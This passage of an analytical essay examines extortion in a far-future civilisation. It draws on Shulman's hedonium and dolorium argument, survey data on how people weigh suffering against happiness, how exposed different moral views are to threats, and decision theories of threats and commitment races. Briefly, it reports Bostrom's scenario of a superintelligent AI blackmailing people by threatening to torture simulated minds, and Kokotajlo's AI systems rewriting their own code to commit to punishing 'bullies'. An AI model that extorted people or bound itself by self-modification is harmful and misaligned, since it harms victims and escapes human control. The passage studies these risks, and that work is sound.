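Carl Shulman argued in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that suffering may take no more energy to produce than happiness. He was writing for hedonistic utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, and who wonder whether humanity's spread through the galaxy would be good on balance. He starts by noting that animals produce very little pleasure or pain compared with what technology could achieve, since only a tiny part of the Sun's output powers nervous systems. A civilisation could in principle run conscious software designed only for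 pleasure or pain. Shulman calls computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". If a civilisation made much of either, it would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The net value of the future then depends on how much hedonium and dolorium people make, how many units of pleasure hedonium yields per joule (H), and how many units of pain dolorium yields per joule (D). Suppose that a civilisation uses 2% of its energy for hedonium and 1% for dolorium. It produces twice as much pleasure as pain if H equals D, but one and a half times as much pain as pleasure if D is three times H.

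Shulman's default guess is that H equals D. If pleasure and pain must involve reflection, memory or decision-making to count, these requirements should be equally demanding for both. He expects the objection that the worst pains in everyday life seem to exceed the best pleasures, and replies that evolution explains the difference. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating gains it only a few, so natural selection favored making injury feel worse than sex feels good. An engineer maximizing pleasure would not face this constraint. Shulman concludes that even quite weak benevolence, or some people's wish for their own bliss, could make the total positive.

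A reader called Gwern objected that the asymmetry might come from physics rather than evolution. More physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pain goes with disorder, pleasure will always be harder to create and maintain. The reply under the post was that evolution attached pain to dysfunction because this helped animals, and that artificial minds need not copy the arrangement. Gwern answered that this depends on whether the minds know what is going on around them. Satisfying a mind that cares about the outside world and has true information about it requires putting that world in order, which takes a lot of resources.

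That answer matters more for threats than either side of the exchange noticed, because Alice doesn't need to tell her captives the truth. Many people would see little value in a mind that is happy only because someone has deceived it, but they would probably still object to torturing a deceived mind. For a victim with these views, creating suffering that matters takes fewer resources than creating happiness that matters, even if H equals D.

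Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone can assess Shulman's claim. He compares it to asking whether a joule yields more fear or more pride, when nobody has said what a unit of either is. One proposal in the philosophical literature is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. But a machine might produce enormous numbers of these without suffering as badly as a human does. Knutsson also points out that H and D measure efficiency, not intensity. Even if the most efficient hardware produced a huge amount of mild pleasure, the worst possible pain could still be far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Both rates also leave out the cost of designing and building the hardware, and pain machines might be easier to build even if they ran no more efficiently.

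In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding asks what justifies the appeal to symmetry. He draws on the Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, no state is better than painlessness, so nothing can balance agony. He adds that severe suffering seems to have helped animals compete in the past, so if the future is highly competitive, its inhabitants may also suffer more intensely than they enjoy themselves.

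Shulman's symmetry is therefore an untested starting guess, and Knutsson's objection applies equally to the claim that D is greater than H. The evolutionary argument does remove one common reason for thinking that suffering must take fewer resources to create than happiness, namely that this is true of humans.

### How people weigh suffering against happiness

Part of the disagreement is about how to define units. Suppose a joule can produce an hour of bliss or an hour of agony, and Bob would accept an hour of agony only in return for five hours of bliss. He can say that the two take the same energy and that agony counts five times as much. Or he can define a unit of agony as the amount that cancels a unit of bliss, and say that a unit of agony takes a fifth as much energy to produce. Shulman notes that some people build a moral weighting into their units in this way, and he wants to keep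 it separate from the physical question.

Some people give suffering extra weight. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral theories, MacAskill counts bads about four to ten times as heavily as goods. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary people's views in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, reported in *Population ethical intuitions*.

In the opening study, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world at all, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Others considered a world in which everyone experienced both states, and on average said people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

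Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers tried to separate intensity from moral weight. In one version, 278 participants had to accept that the happiness and the suffering were mild and equally intense, and that an hour of one followed by an hour of the other would feel neutral overall to the people experiencing them. The average requirement fell to 62% for happy people and 60% for happy time, or about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants chose 50% or 51%. The others must have averaged about 67%, or twice as much happiness as suffering.

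Another version, with 356 participants, gives a reason not to treat these percentages as exchange rates. It used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with mild feelings at −1 and +1.

| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Average share of happy people required | Share required if feelings simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% | 50% |
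| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% | 1% |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the scale. If feelings are added up, one blissful person makes up for 100 slightly unhappy ones, yet participants wanted most of the population to be blissful. For mild happiness against extreme suffering, they asked for a smaller share of happy people than the arithmetic requires. Their answers moved in the right direction when the intensities changed, but by far too little to measure how much they would give up to prevent a given amount of pain.

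The extra weight on suffering also disappeared when Caviola and colleagues changed the question. They asked 157 people how much better or worse a world of a million people with neutral lives would become if one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person joined it. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, adding the happy person scored 5.06 and adding the unhappy one 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. A larger follow-up found the same balance in an empty world and in a world of ten billion. The extra weight on suffering reappeared when people chose between two civilisations that differed only in size. Their preference for the smaller of two unhappy civilisations was stronger than their preference for the larger of two happy ones. When the sizes were one billion and ten billion, they even preferred the smaller happy civilisation, and their preference for the smaller unhappy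 one was at its strongest.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes from these results that most people's views already favour preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, was more sceptical because the average views look inconsistent. People give suffering extra weight, yet think it slightly good to add someone whose life is neutral.

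For extortion, the average matters less than the differences between people, because Alice can choose whom to threaten. She can look for someone who thinks a little suffering outweighs a great deal of happiness, and avoid the 37% who weigh the two about equally.

### Choosing the harm

The threatener can also choose what to threaten. Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats of specific harm give more leverage than threats to destroy or withhold something good. They offer little argument for this view, but it is plausible.

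Alice can withhold only what she would otherwise have provided. If she was never going to build Bob a paradise, refusing to build one leaves him where he would have been without her, and asking for something in return for building it is offering a trade. If she was going to build it for her own reasons, she has to give up something she wants in order to punish him. But she can invent any harm to threaten him with, so she can study what he cannot bear and choose the version that takes the fewest of her resources. She can also choose a harm that nobody else minds. This helps her avoid a risk that Baumann describes in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where a threat against values shared by several powerful parties may bring retaliation from all of them.

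A threat is also cheaper than a promise when it works. A commenter on Shulman's post asked whether threats of "supertorture" would be any more common than promises of "super-pleasure". Suppose that, for 500, Alice can create either a good that Bob would pay up to 1,000 to have or a harm that he would pay up to 1,000 to avoid, and that she asks him for 800 in both cases. If he accepts the promise, she has to deliver, and she keeps 300. If he gives in to the threat, she does nothing and keeps 800. If he refuses, the promise costs her nothing, but the threat costs her 500 to carry out. If Bob is equally likely to accept either, the threat is the better bet when he says yes more than half the time, whatever the price and the cost. But Bob has more reason to refuse a threat than a fair offer, above all because paying may invite more threats.

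### Simulated minds as hostages

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought a version of this to a wide audience. It discusses the possibility that a superintelligent AI could create conscious simulated minds and threaten to mistreat them in order to blackmail people outside the computer. Bostrom classes this as a form of "mind crime", his term for wrongs committed against minds inside a computer's own workings.

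Such hostages would suit an extortionist well. Kidnappers have to capture someone, but Alice could create her hostages on private hardware, as many as she could afford. She could model them on people Bob loves or animals he worries about. If he paid, she could switch them off and use the machines for something else.

Bob would have to believe that the simulated minds could suffer, and that Alice was really running them. Suppose their torment would be as bad for him as losing 10,000, and would cost Alice 500. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that software can be conscious, the expected harm falls to 1,000, still twice the cost. If he also thinks there is only a 30% chance that she has built what she describes, it falls to 300, which is less than the cost. Making ten times as many hostages would not help Alice, because her costs would also rise tenfold. Bob has good reason to doubt that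 she is running the minds, since faking a recording of a suffering mind would be much cheaper than running one.

A commenter on the Reflective Disequilibrium post suggested that hostages of this kind would appear mainly in futures that also contain a lot of deliberately created happiness. If powerful groups want to fill space with bliss, their rivals can extort them by threatening to fill it with agony. If nobody powerful cares about bliss or agony, such threats are useless, but nobody will create much bliss either. On this view, the amounts of happiness and suffering that Shulman compares rise and fall together, and the benevolence that he hopes will produce more happiness than suffering also makes extortion possible.

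### What extortion needs

This doesn't depend on suffering being cheaper to create than happiness, or counting for more. Suppose Bob weighs the two equally, and happy and unhappy lives cost the same to create. He cares most about simulated minds modelled on his family, then about animals, then about strangers. The table shows how much he would value the first 500 spent on each. He would value further spending on the same thing much less.

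| Where the 500 goes | Spent on happiness | Spent on suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Minds modelled on Bob's family | +10,000 | −10,000 |
| Animals | +2,000 | −2,000 |
| Strangers | +400 | −400 |

Bob has already paid for the happy family and the happy animals, because each was worth far more to him than 500. The best remaining use of 500 would gain him only 400. But the opportunities to hurt him remain, because nobody wanted to use them for their own sake. Alice can still spend 500 to do him 10,000 of harm, the same threat ratio of 20 that she had with her button. In general, people use up the inexpensive ways to create value but not the inexpensive ways to cause harm, so a threatener who can choose among all the harms can usually find one that does a lot of damage for little spending.

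This does not work against every victim. Suppose instead that Bob cares only about total pleasure minus total pain, with no special concern for family or animals and no diminishing returns. If H equals D, 500 buys the same amount of happiness or suffering wherever anyone spends it, so Alice can do as much harm with 500 as Bob can do good. Her threat ratio is exactly 1, and by Nash's rule the threat gains her nothing. To gain from threatening this Bob, she needs suffering to cost less to produce than happiness, or Bob to give it more weight, or the suffering to be a by-product of something she almost wants to do anyway. For example, a cruel farm that costs a million to build and run, and earns back all but 500, costs her only 500.

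So extortion needs only one harm that the threatener can inflict with less than the victim would give up to avoid it. Destruction that takes few resources can be that harm if the threatener can reach the victim's possessions. Against nearly everyone else, the threatener can find such a harm because they can choose which one to threaten, whether or not Shulman is right about engineered minds.

The resources needed to create suffering and the moral weight of that suffering matter again once somebody carries out a threat. The damage, as a share of the value of spending all resources on happiness, is the fraction of resources spent on executed threats, times D/H, times the extra weight given to suffering. If executed threats consumed 1% of all resources and H equalled D, MacAskill's weights of four to ten would put the damage at 4% to 10% of the value of the best possible future.

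## Which moral views are most exposed to extortion

A threatener can find some harm to use against almost anyone, but people with different moral views stand to lose very different amounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare these views by asking how good the future would be, according to each view, if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of all resources. The answer depends on whether the view limits how good or bad the world can be, and on how it weighs good against bad.

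### Ceilings and floors

On resource-linear views, value grows in proportion to resources, without limit. The part of the universe that humanity could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. Many people find this hard to accept, since it implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

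Bounded views avoid this by putting a ceiling on the good. If the ceiling is low enough to fit ordinary intuitions, one flourishing solar system gets at least halfway to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a view that puts the ceiling on that total is almost linear over such a small range.

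People with bounded views can aggregate goods and bads jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the ceiling to what is left, or separately, by applying one limit to the goods and another to the bads and then adding the results. Suppose, for illustration, that x star systems full of good things are worth x/(x + 1), so that one system gets halfway to a ceiling of 1, and that x systems full of bad things are worth −x/(x + 1). Under joint aggregation, a future with ten good systems and one bad one is better than a future with five good systems and no bad ones, at 0.90 against 0.83. Under separate aggregation it is much worse, at 0.41 against 0.83.

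The gap between the joint and separate scores becomes extreme at a cosmic scale. The affectable universe has about 10²² stars. If one of them is surrounded by misery and all the others by flourishing, the joint score is still almost exactly 1, but the separate score falls to about 0.5. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is a few millionths of a cent.

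### What executed threats would cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives these verdicts for a world in which groups trade with each other but also carry out some threats:

| Ceiling on goods? | How goods and bads combine | How bads count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | Not much more than goods | Mostly great future likely |
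| Yes | Jointly | Much more than goods | Mostly great future unlikely |
| Yes | Separately | Floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Net value of zero at most |
| Yes | Separately | No floor, or one far deeper than the ceiling is high | Probably worse than nothing |
| No | Either way | Not much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups' favourite uses of resources are also good on this view |
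| No | Either way | Much more than goods | Mostly great future unlikely |

The two expect that if nobody carried out such threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly great future only on the linear views. So threats make the most difference to people with bounded views, who could otherwise have got nearly everything they wanted with little loss to anyone else. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants only their own neighbourhood to be a certain way and the rest of the future to contain nothing repugnant. Such a person is very easy to satisfy through trade, but also very easy to threaten, because someone could threaten to create something repugnant in any galaxy.

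Only one type of view in the table does well under threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it implausible. Suppose N goods balance one bad. On a view with joint aggregation and a low ceiling, a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods have a total value of zero, but adding one happy solar system makes that future mostly great. They find it strange that so small a change could matter so much. They think the least implausible kind of bounded view is perhaps one with separate aggregation and no meaningful floor, and on that view executed threats probably make the future worse than nothing.

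The verdicts for joint aggregation also depend on what fills the rest of the universe. If most of it is full of good things, there is far more good than is needed to reach a low ceiling, and the surplus can absorb the bad. On MacAskill's weights, which count bads four to ten times as heavily as goods, executed threats would have to consume between a tenth and a fifth of all resources before the surplus ran out. After that, the future would quickly become terrible. But the surplus exists only if other groups fill their galaxies with things that are good on the view in question, so a satiable group that trades away the rest of the universe may lose this protection. If everything beyond the Milky Way is neutral, for example, two galaxies of misery outweigh everything good in the Milky Way.

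The table also assumes that whatever a threatener produces is bad on the view in question. If Alice punishes a collector by smashing his statues, a utilitarian loses almost nothing. But suffering is bad on nearly every view, so it's a natural thing to threaten many different victims with. People with suffering-focused views would therefore lose from threats against others, even if nobody ever threatened them.

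Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should be highly uncertain about which view is right, so preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires some sacrifice. How much effort it is worth depends on how we compare value across the views. In an illustration, they give equal credence to three views, set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each, and put the worst feasible future at −1 on two and −10,000 on the third. Averaged across the views, a gamble between the best and worst futures is then worse than extinction if the chance of the worst exceeds about one in 3,300. If the worst future is instead set at −1 on all three views, and the third view's best future is scaled down to 0.0001 to match, that threshold rises to 40%.

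### How much a threatener can demand

Threatening the holders of a moral view can be unprofitable even if executed threats do great damage on that view. The profit depends on how much the holders would give up to prevent the harm and how much the threatener would have to give up to inflict it. The calculations from here on are not Moorhouse and MacAskill's.

Suppose Alice and Bob each own ten billion galaxies and both have linear values. Each values a galaxy they use in their own way at 1 and, threats aside, doesn't care how the other uses theirs. Alice threatens to fill k of her galaxies with something Bob hates, and he considers each of these w times as bad as one of his own is good. (Perhaps w is above 1 because misery takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, or because Bob gives it more moral weight.) If she carried out the threat, Alice would lose k and Bob would lose wk, so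 he would give up as many as wk galaxies to prevent it. The table takes k to be 10 million, a thousandth of what Alice owns. The last column uses Nash's rule, under which Bob gives Alice half the difference between his loss and hers.

| Weight Bob gives to the harm (w) | Most he would give up | Transfer under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million galaxies | None |
| 4 | 40 million | 15 million |
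| 10 | 100 million | 45 million |
| 100 | 1 billion | 495 million |

At w = 1, the most Alice can demand is what she would lose by carrying out the threat. If she demands that much, she comes out ahead on average only if Bob gives in more than half the time, and he has no reason to give in to a demand that large. At w = 100, she can demand a hundred times what she would lose. Threatening to use just 1% of her galaxies then confronts him with a harm as large as the value of everything he owns.

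So people with suffering-focused views are especially exposed to extortion. The same may be true of everyone with a linear view, since the billionth galaxy of misery is as bad for them as the first. For the same reason, Alice's linear view doesn't help her here.

There is an exception when Bob approves of what Alice would otherwise do. If she wants to fill her galaxies with happy copies of herself, and Bob thinks their happiness is as good as anyone else's, then carrying out her threat both removes that happiness and adds misery. At w = 1, he loses 2 for every 1 that she loses. So the kind of overlap that makes trade between linear views possible also gives each group more power over the other.

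### A threatener with galaxies to spare

The calculation changes if Alice is nearly satiated. Suppose she values galaxies near her home at 1 each and distant ones at 0.001 each. Bob, who counts good and bad equally and values all galaxies the same, owns a million of the nearby ones. Alice threatens to fill 10 million distant galaxies with misery unless he gives her his nearby ones.

If Alice carried out the threat, her loss would be equivalent to only 10,000 nearby galaxies, and she stands to gain a million if Bob gives in. Bob would lose 1 million by giving in and 10 million if she carried out the threat. The threat is worth making if he gives in more than about 1% of the time. If Alice valued distant galaxies as much as nearby ones, he would have to give in more than 91% of the time. Bob is exposed even though his view is symmetric, because Alice can hurt him with resources she hardly wants.

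This works only if she wants something from Bob other than distant galaxies. If she demanded those, her gain would be worth a thousandth as much, just like her costs, so the threat would be no more worthwhile than before. That may often be the case. As Will MacAskill writes in his summary of the argument, many groups might come to value resources linearly once they have satisfied their other preferences. He imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps. For such a collector, threatening Bob to get more galaxies is worthwhile only if w is above 1.

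Alice could also trade distant galaxies for the nearby ones. Bob would accept slightly more than one distant galaxy for each, and she would be willing to give as many as 1,000. With no threats on either side, Nash's rule sets the rate at about 500. Her net gain would be half the value of the galaxies she received, and Bob would come out about 500 million galaxies ahead. Threatening him would be better for her than this trade only if he gave in more than about half the time. If he did give in, he would lose a million galaxies. Alice barely values her distant galaxies, which is why the trade is so good for both of them and why she loses so little by making the threat.

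### What it costs to give in

Someone with a linear view also loses value in proportion to the resources they hand over. If Bob hands over a billion of his ten billion galaxies, he gives up a tenth of what he could have achieved, and he can't make up for it by using the rest better if he was already using them well. He therefore has reason to resist every demand and look for alternatives to giving in.

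Suppose Bob needs only the Milky Way to reach his ceiling, aggregates separately, and has no floor. He would give up nearly all his other galaxies to prevent one solar system of misery, so an extortionist could get more from him than from almost anyone with a linear view. He would lose very little by his own standards. The main losers would be people who would have done something valuable with those galaxies, perhaps after buying them from him. Giving in would also leave him with less to offer the next extortionist, and if he ever refused one, the resulting misery could destroy most of the future's value by his standards.

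A floor would limit this exposure. On the formula above, the first solar system of misery lowers the value of the future by 0.5, the second by 0.17, and the 101st by only 0.0001. If cruelty or neglect has already produced a hundred such systems somewhere among 10²² stars, Alice has little left to threaten Bob with, but those systems have also cancelled nearly all the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find a meaningful floor implausible, because close to it, someone who accepted the floor would have to approve of creating any amount of extra misery in return for a small amount of good.

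People with suffering-focused views might be safe from extortion because they have little to take. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would give up any number of galaxies to prevent it, but an extorter gains nothing by threatening someone who owns none. Cosmic-scale moral views are rare today. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a million is altruistic, then about one in 100,000 people with approximately linear preferences will be.

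This protection may not last, though. If trade works as hoped, a small group of total utilitarians could own every galaxy except ours, which would make them the richest target for extortion. Alice can also demand things other than galaxies, such as votes or silence.

### Parties who will not threaten back

Bob could also answer Alice with a threat. Suppose that each owns ten billion galaxies again, that both have linear values, and that each can fill 10 million of their galaxies with something the other considers ten times as bad, per galaxy, as owning a galaxy is good. Under Nash's rule, nothing changes hands if both make the threat, but Bob hands over 45 million galaxies if only Alice is willing to make it.

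Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that people with the correct moral view would often be in Bob's position. A few such losses would matter little, but they could add up. If Bob gives in to repeated demands, each for a tenth of his remaining galaxies, he has less than half his original galaxies after seven demands and less than a tenth after 22. Although nobody has carried out a threat or created any misery, nine tenths of what Bob could have achieved is gone, because on his view the galaxies he lost are now worth nothing.

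How much Bob's scruples limit the threats he can make depends on what they forbid. If he refuses only to cause suffering, he can still threaten Alice with something he considers harmless. For example, Forethought's essay suggests that very rich people might want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival. If Alice wants this, Bob could threaten to build more installations than she does, which would upset her without hurting anyone else. He would be unable to respond with any threat only if he thought it wrong to make threats, whatever they involve.

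Many people think making threats is wrong, but not every moral view implies this. A utilitarian who expects Alice to waste her galaxies has a reason to threaten her if the threat is likely to work and unlikely to end in disaster. The worry about scrupulous victims is therefore strongest if the correct moral view forbids threats in themselves. If it judges threats only by their results, people who hold it may be as willing as Alice to make them.

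## Committing never to yield, and punishing those who threaten

Bob can also protect himself by making it known that he will never pay. In Baumann's example, Alice would then have nothing to gain by threatening to press her button, but only if she believes him before she makes the threat. If she doesn't, Bob must either lose 10,000 or pay and show that his policy was a bluff.

### Parfit's desert island

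In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) explored this idea in an imaginary world where nobody can deceive anyone and people always do what is best for themselves. Someone in that world can gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, even at their own expense. Everyone else gives in because they can see that the threats are not bluffs. Their best defence is to become "threat-ignorers", who disregard threats even when doing so makes things worse for them. A threat-fulfiller leaves them alone, because he would gain nothing by threatening them and would then have to carry out the threat.

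Parfit then imagines two men on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. He enslaves the other man by threatening to set it off. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. So the slave turns himself into a threat-ignorer. The master can clearly see this, and the slavery ends. One day the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both men die.

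Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because the risk was small and freedom was worth a great deal. But he thinks refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because the man knew that refusing would kill him and help nobody. On this view, we can have good reason to acquire a disposition without having good reason to act on it.

Philosophers had debated the same question about nuclear retaliation. Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents an attack, even if retaliating would be wrong. His toxin puzzle shows how hard it can be to form such an intention. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you are due to drink the toxin, so you will have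 no reason to drink it. Knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention.

David Gauthier at first took the opposite view, that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to carry it out. By 1994 he applied this only to plans that leave you better off than if you had never adopted them. The narrower view still supports keeping promises, but not carrying out a failed threat, since you would have done better not to make it. By that standard, whether Parfit's slave was right to refuse seems to depend on whether his time of freedom was worth more than the years of slavery he would otherwise have had.

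### A blackmailer who can predict the victim

Decision theorists study cases where the threatener can predict how the victim will respond. Suppose Alice has information that would cost her and Bob a million dollars each if published. She writes a program that will publish it unless Bob sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that Bob will pay. Should he pay if he receives her demand?

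Under causal decision theory, people choose the act with the best effects. The program is already running, so Bob pays 1,000 to save a million. Under evidential decision theory, people choose the act that would be the best news about their situation, and Bob also pays in this case.

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, Bob follows the policy that would have looked best before he learned anything about his situation. Alice never starts the program if his policy is to refuse, so he refuses. Bob also refuses under functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents as an alternative to the causal and evidential theories. He asks which output of his decision procedure would have the best results, knowing that Alice's prediction depends on that procedure too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are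 for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes this as taking into account every instance of one's own algorithm. When Alice works out what Bob would do, she is in effect running another instance of his.

Alice may also start the program because she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The table shows Bob's average loss if she sometimes does this.

| Bob's policy | Alice makes no mistakes | She wrongly targets 1 refuser in 2,000 | She wrongly targets 1 refuser in 500 |
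|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |

Refusing is the better policy as long as Alice wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in 1,000, a threshold equal to the demand divided by the harm. A Bob who follows updateless or functional decision theory would therefore pay in the last column, so these theories don't imply that people should ignore every threat.

The two camps disagree about the middle column. When a letter does reach a refuser, he knows that Alice has misjudged him and that refusing will cost him a million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewing functional decision theory, explains that Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Refusers do better on average, so Soares and Yudkowsky count refusing as rational. Parfit's reasoning suggests that this is a good reason to become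 a refuser, but no reason to refuse once the program is running. Schwarz also describes a middle course, binding oneself in advance, which Wolfgang Spohn endorses for a related puzzle about predictors. Both camps can agree that Bob should bind himself if he gets the chance.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note in passing that some decision theories may be more vulnerable to threats than others. In one case from this literature, Bob hears a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him a million. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask him for 1,000. She explains that she writes only in two cases: if there are no termites and he will pay, or if there are termites and he will refuse. If Bob follows evidential decision theory, he pays, since people who pay after getting this letter never have termites. But paying doesn't remove termites. If the rumour has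 a 1% chance of being true, a policy of paying costs Bob 990 on average and leaves him just as likely to have termites.

| Bob's decision theory | Program that will publish the secret | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Pays | Pays |
| Causal | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless or functional | Refuses | Refuses |

The first column assumes that Alice makes no mistakes. In the second, the predictor can take money from an evidential Bob without threatening him.

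### When refusing doesn't deter

Many real threateners would not respond to Bob's policy as Alice does. Some have never heard of it or don't believe it. Others gain a reputation for ruthlessness by carrying out threats, or want to hurt Bob anyway.

If each threatener demands 1,000 and threatens a harm of 10,000, someone who receives ten threats in his life and always pays loses 10,000. Someone who always refuses loses the same amount if one threatener in ten carries out the threat. This break-even fraction is again the demand divided by the harm, so the case for refusing is stronger when the demand is larger relative to the harm. These figures assume that people who pay and people who refuse receive the same number of threats. People who pay probably receive more, which further strengthens the case for refusing.

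If Bob's policy fails, someone else may suffer for it. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals, for example, the animals are the ones harmed, and they did not choose to take the risk. Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering would have to be very confident that refusing prevents more of it than giving in before adopting this policy.

### Racing to commit

Alice can answer Bob's policy by committing herself first, since he does better by paying once he sees that she is certain to press the button. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that people who care only about consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats. So each wants to be the first to commit.

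For Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on what each party knows when it decides, not on clock time. Once Bob learns of Alice's commitment he has to adapt to it, so he wants to bind himself before he learns much about her. This gives people an incentive to make binding decisions when they know the least.

Even purely defensive commitments can then conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose two such systems, Alice and Bob, have 100 to divide, and Bob has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Alice about 67 and Bob 33, because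 she could have got 100 and he only 50. If Alice will fight anyone who offers her less than 67, and Bob will fight anyone who asks for more than 50, they will fight even though each wants only what it considers a fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this problem and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may act on them before they are wise enough. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and was lucky that she couldn't commit to it. To the objection that costly threats are rare among people today, he replies that AI systems could bind themselves by changing their own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

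Defenders of functional decision theory might say that Bob doesn't need to race, because whenever he learns of the threat, he will do what he would have wanted to commit to. But if Alice reasons the same way from different starting beliefs, each may end up with a policy that makes sense only if the other gives way. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side could avoid simulating the other until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped that the method would stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Another proposal gives every commitment a waiting period, during which each side can see what the other has chosen and withdraw its own commitment.

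### Refusing some of the time

Bob could refuse an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, instead of always refusing it. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule of this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob do equal work to obtain something worth 10, and Alice proposes how to divide it. If Bob refuses, both get nothing. He thinks 5 each is fair, but she proposes 6 for herself and 4 for him.

If Alice demands 6 and Bob accepts with probability q, she expects 6 × q. An even split would give her 5 for certain, so demanding 6 leaves her worse off if q is below 5/6. Bob therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, perhaps by rolling a die and refusing on a six, with a tiny extra chance of refusing. He accepts any demand x above 5 with a probability just under 5/x.

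| Alice asks for | Bob accepts just under | Alice expects just under | Bob expects about | Expected waste about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fair) | always accepts | exactly 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 98% | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Bob does worse under this policy than he would by giving in whenever Alice makes an unfair demand. He would get 4 by accepting her 6–4 split, but expects only about 3.3 under the policy. The benefit is that she has no reason to ask for more than 5. The policy also limits the damage when the two honestly disagree about fairness. If Alice thinks she deserves 67 of the 100 and Bob thinks she deserves 50, he would accept her proposal just under 75% of the time. They would lose everything about a quarter of the time, whereas two agents with rigid commitments would be certain to fight.

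The same method works against threats. In Baumann's example, Bob could pay up to a third of the time, and Alice would still expect to gain nothing. But if pressing the button cost her 50 instead of 500, she would make 300 per threat on average at that rate, and Bob would have to pay less than 5% of the time to deter her. If he can't tell how much a threat would cost to carry out, it is safer to refuse almost always.

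Bob also needs to see clearly what Alice is asking for. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly and either accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as the second player's view of the claim gets noisier. If the game is repeated, the second player can deter aggressive claims as long as both players see the same signal of what the first player claimed. If only the second player sees the signal, deterrence may be impossible. So Bob's policy works best when Alice can check that he refused because of what she asked for.

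### Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

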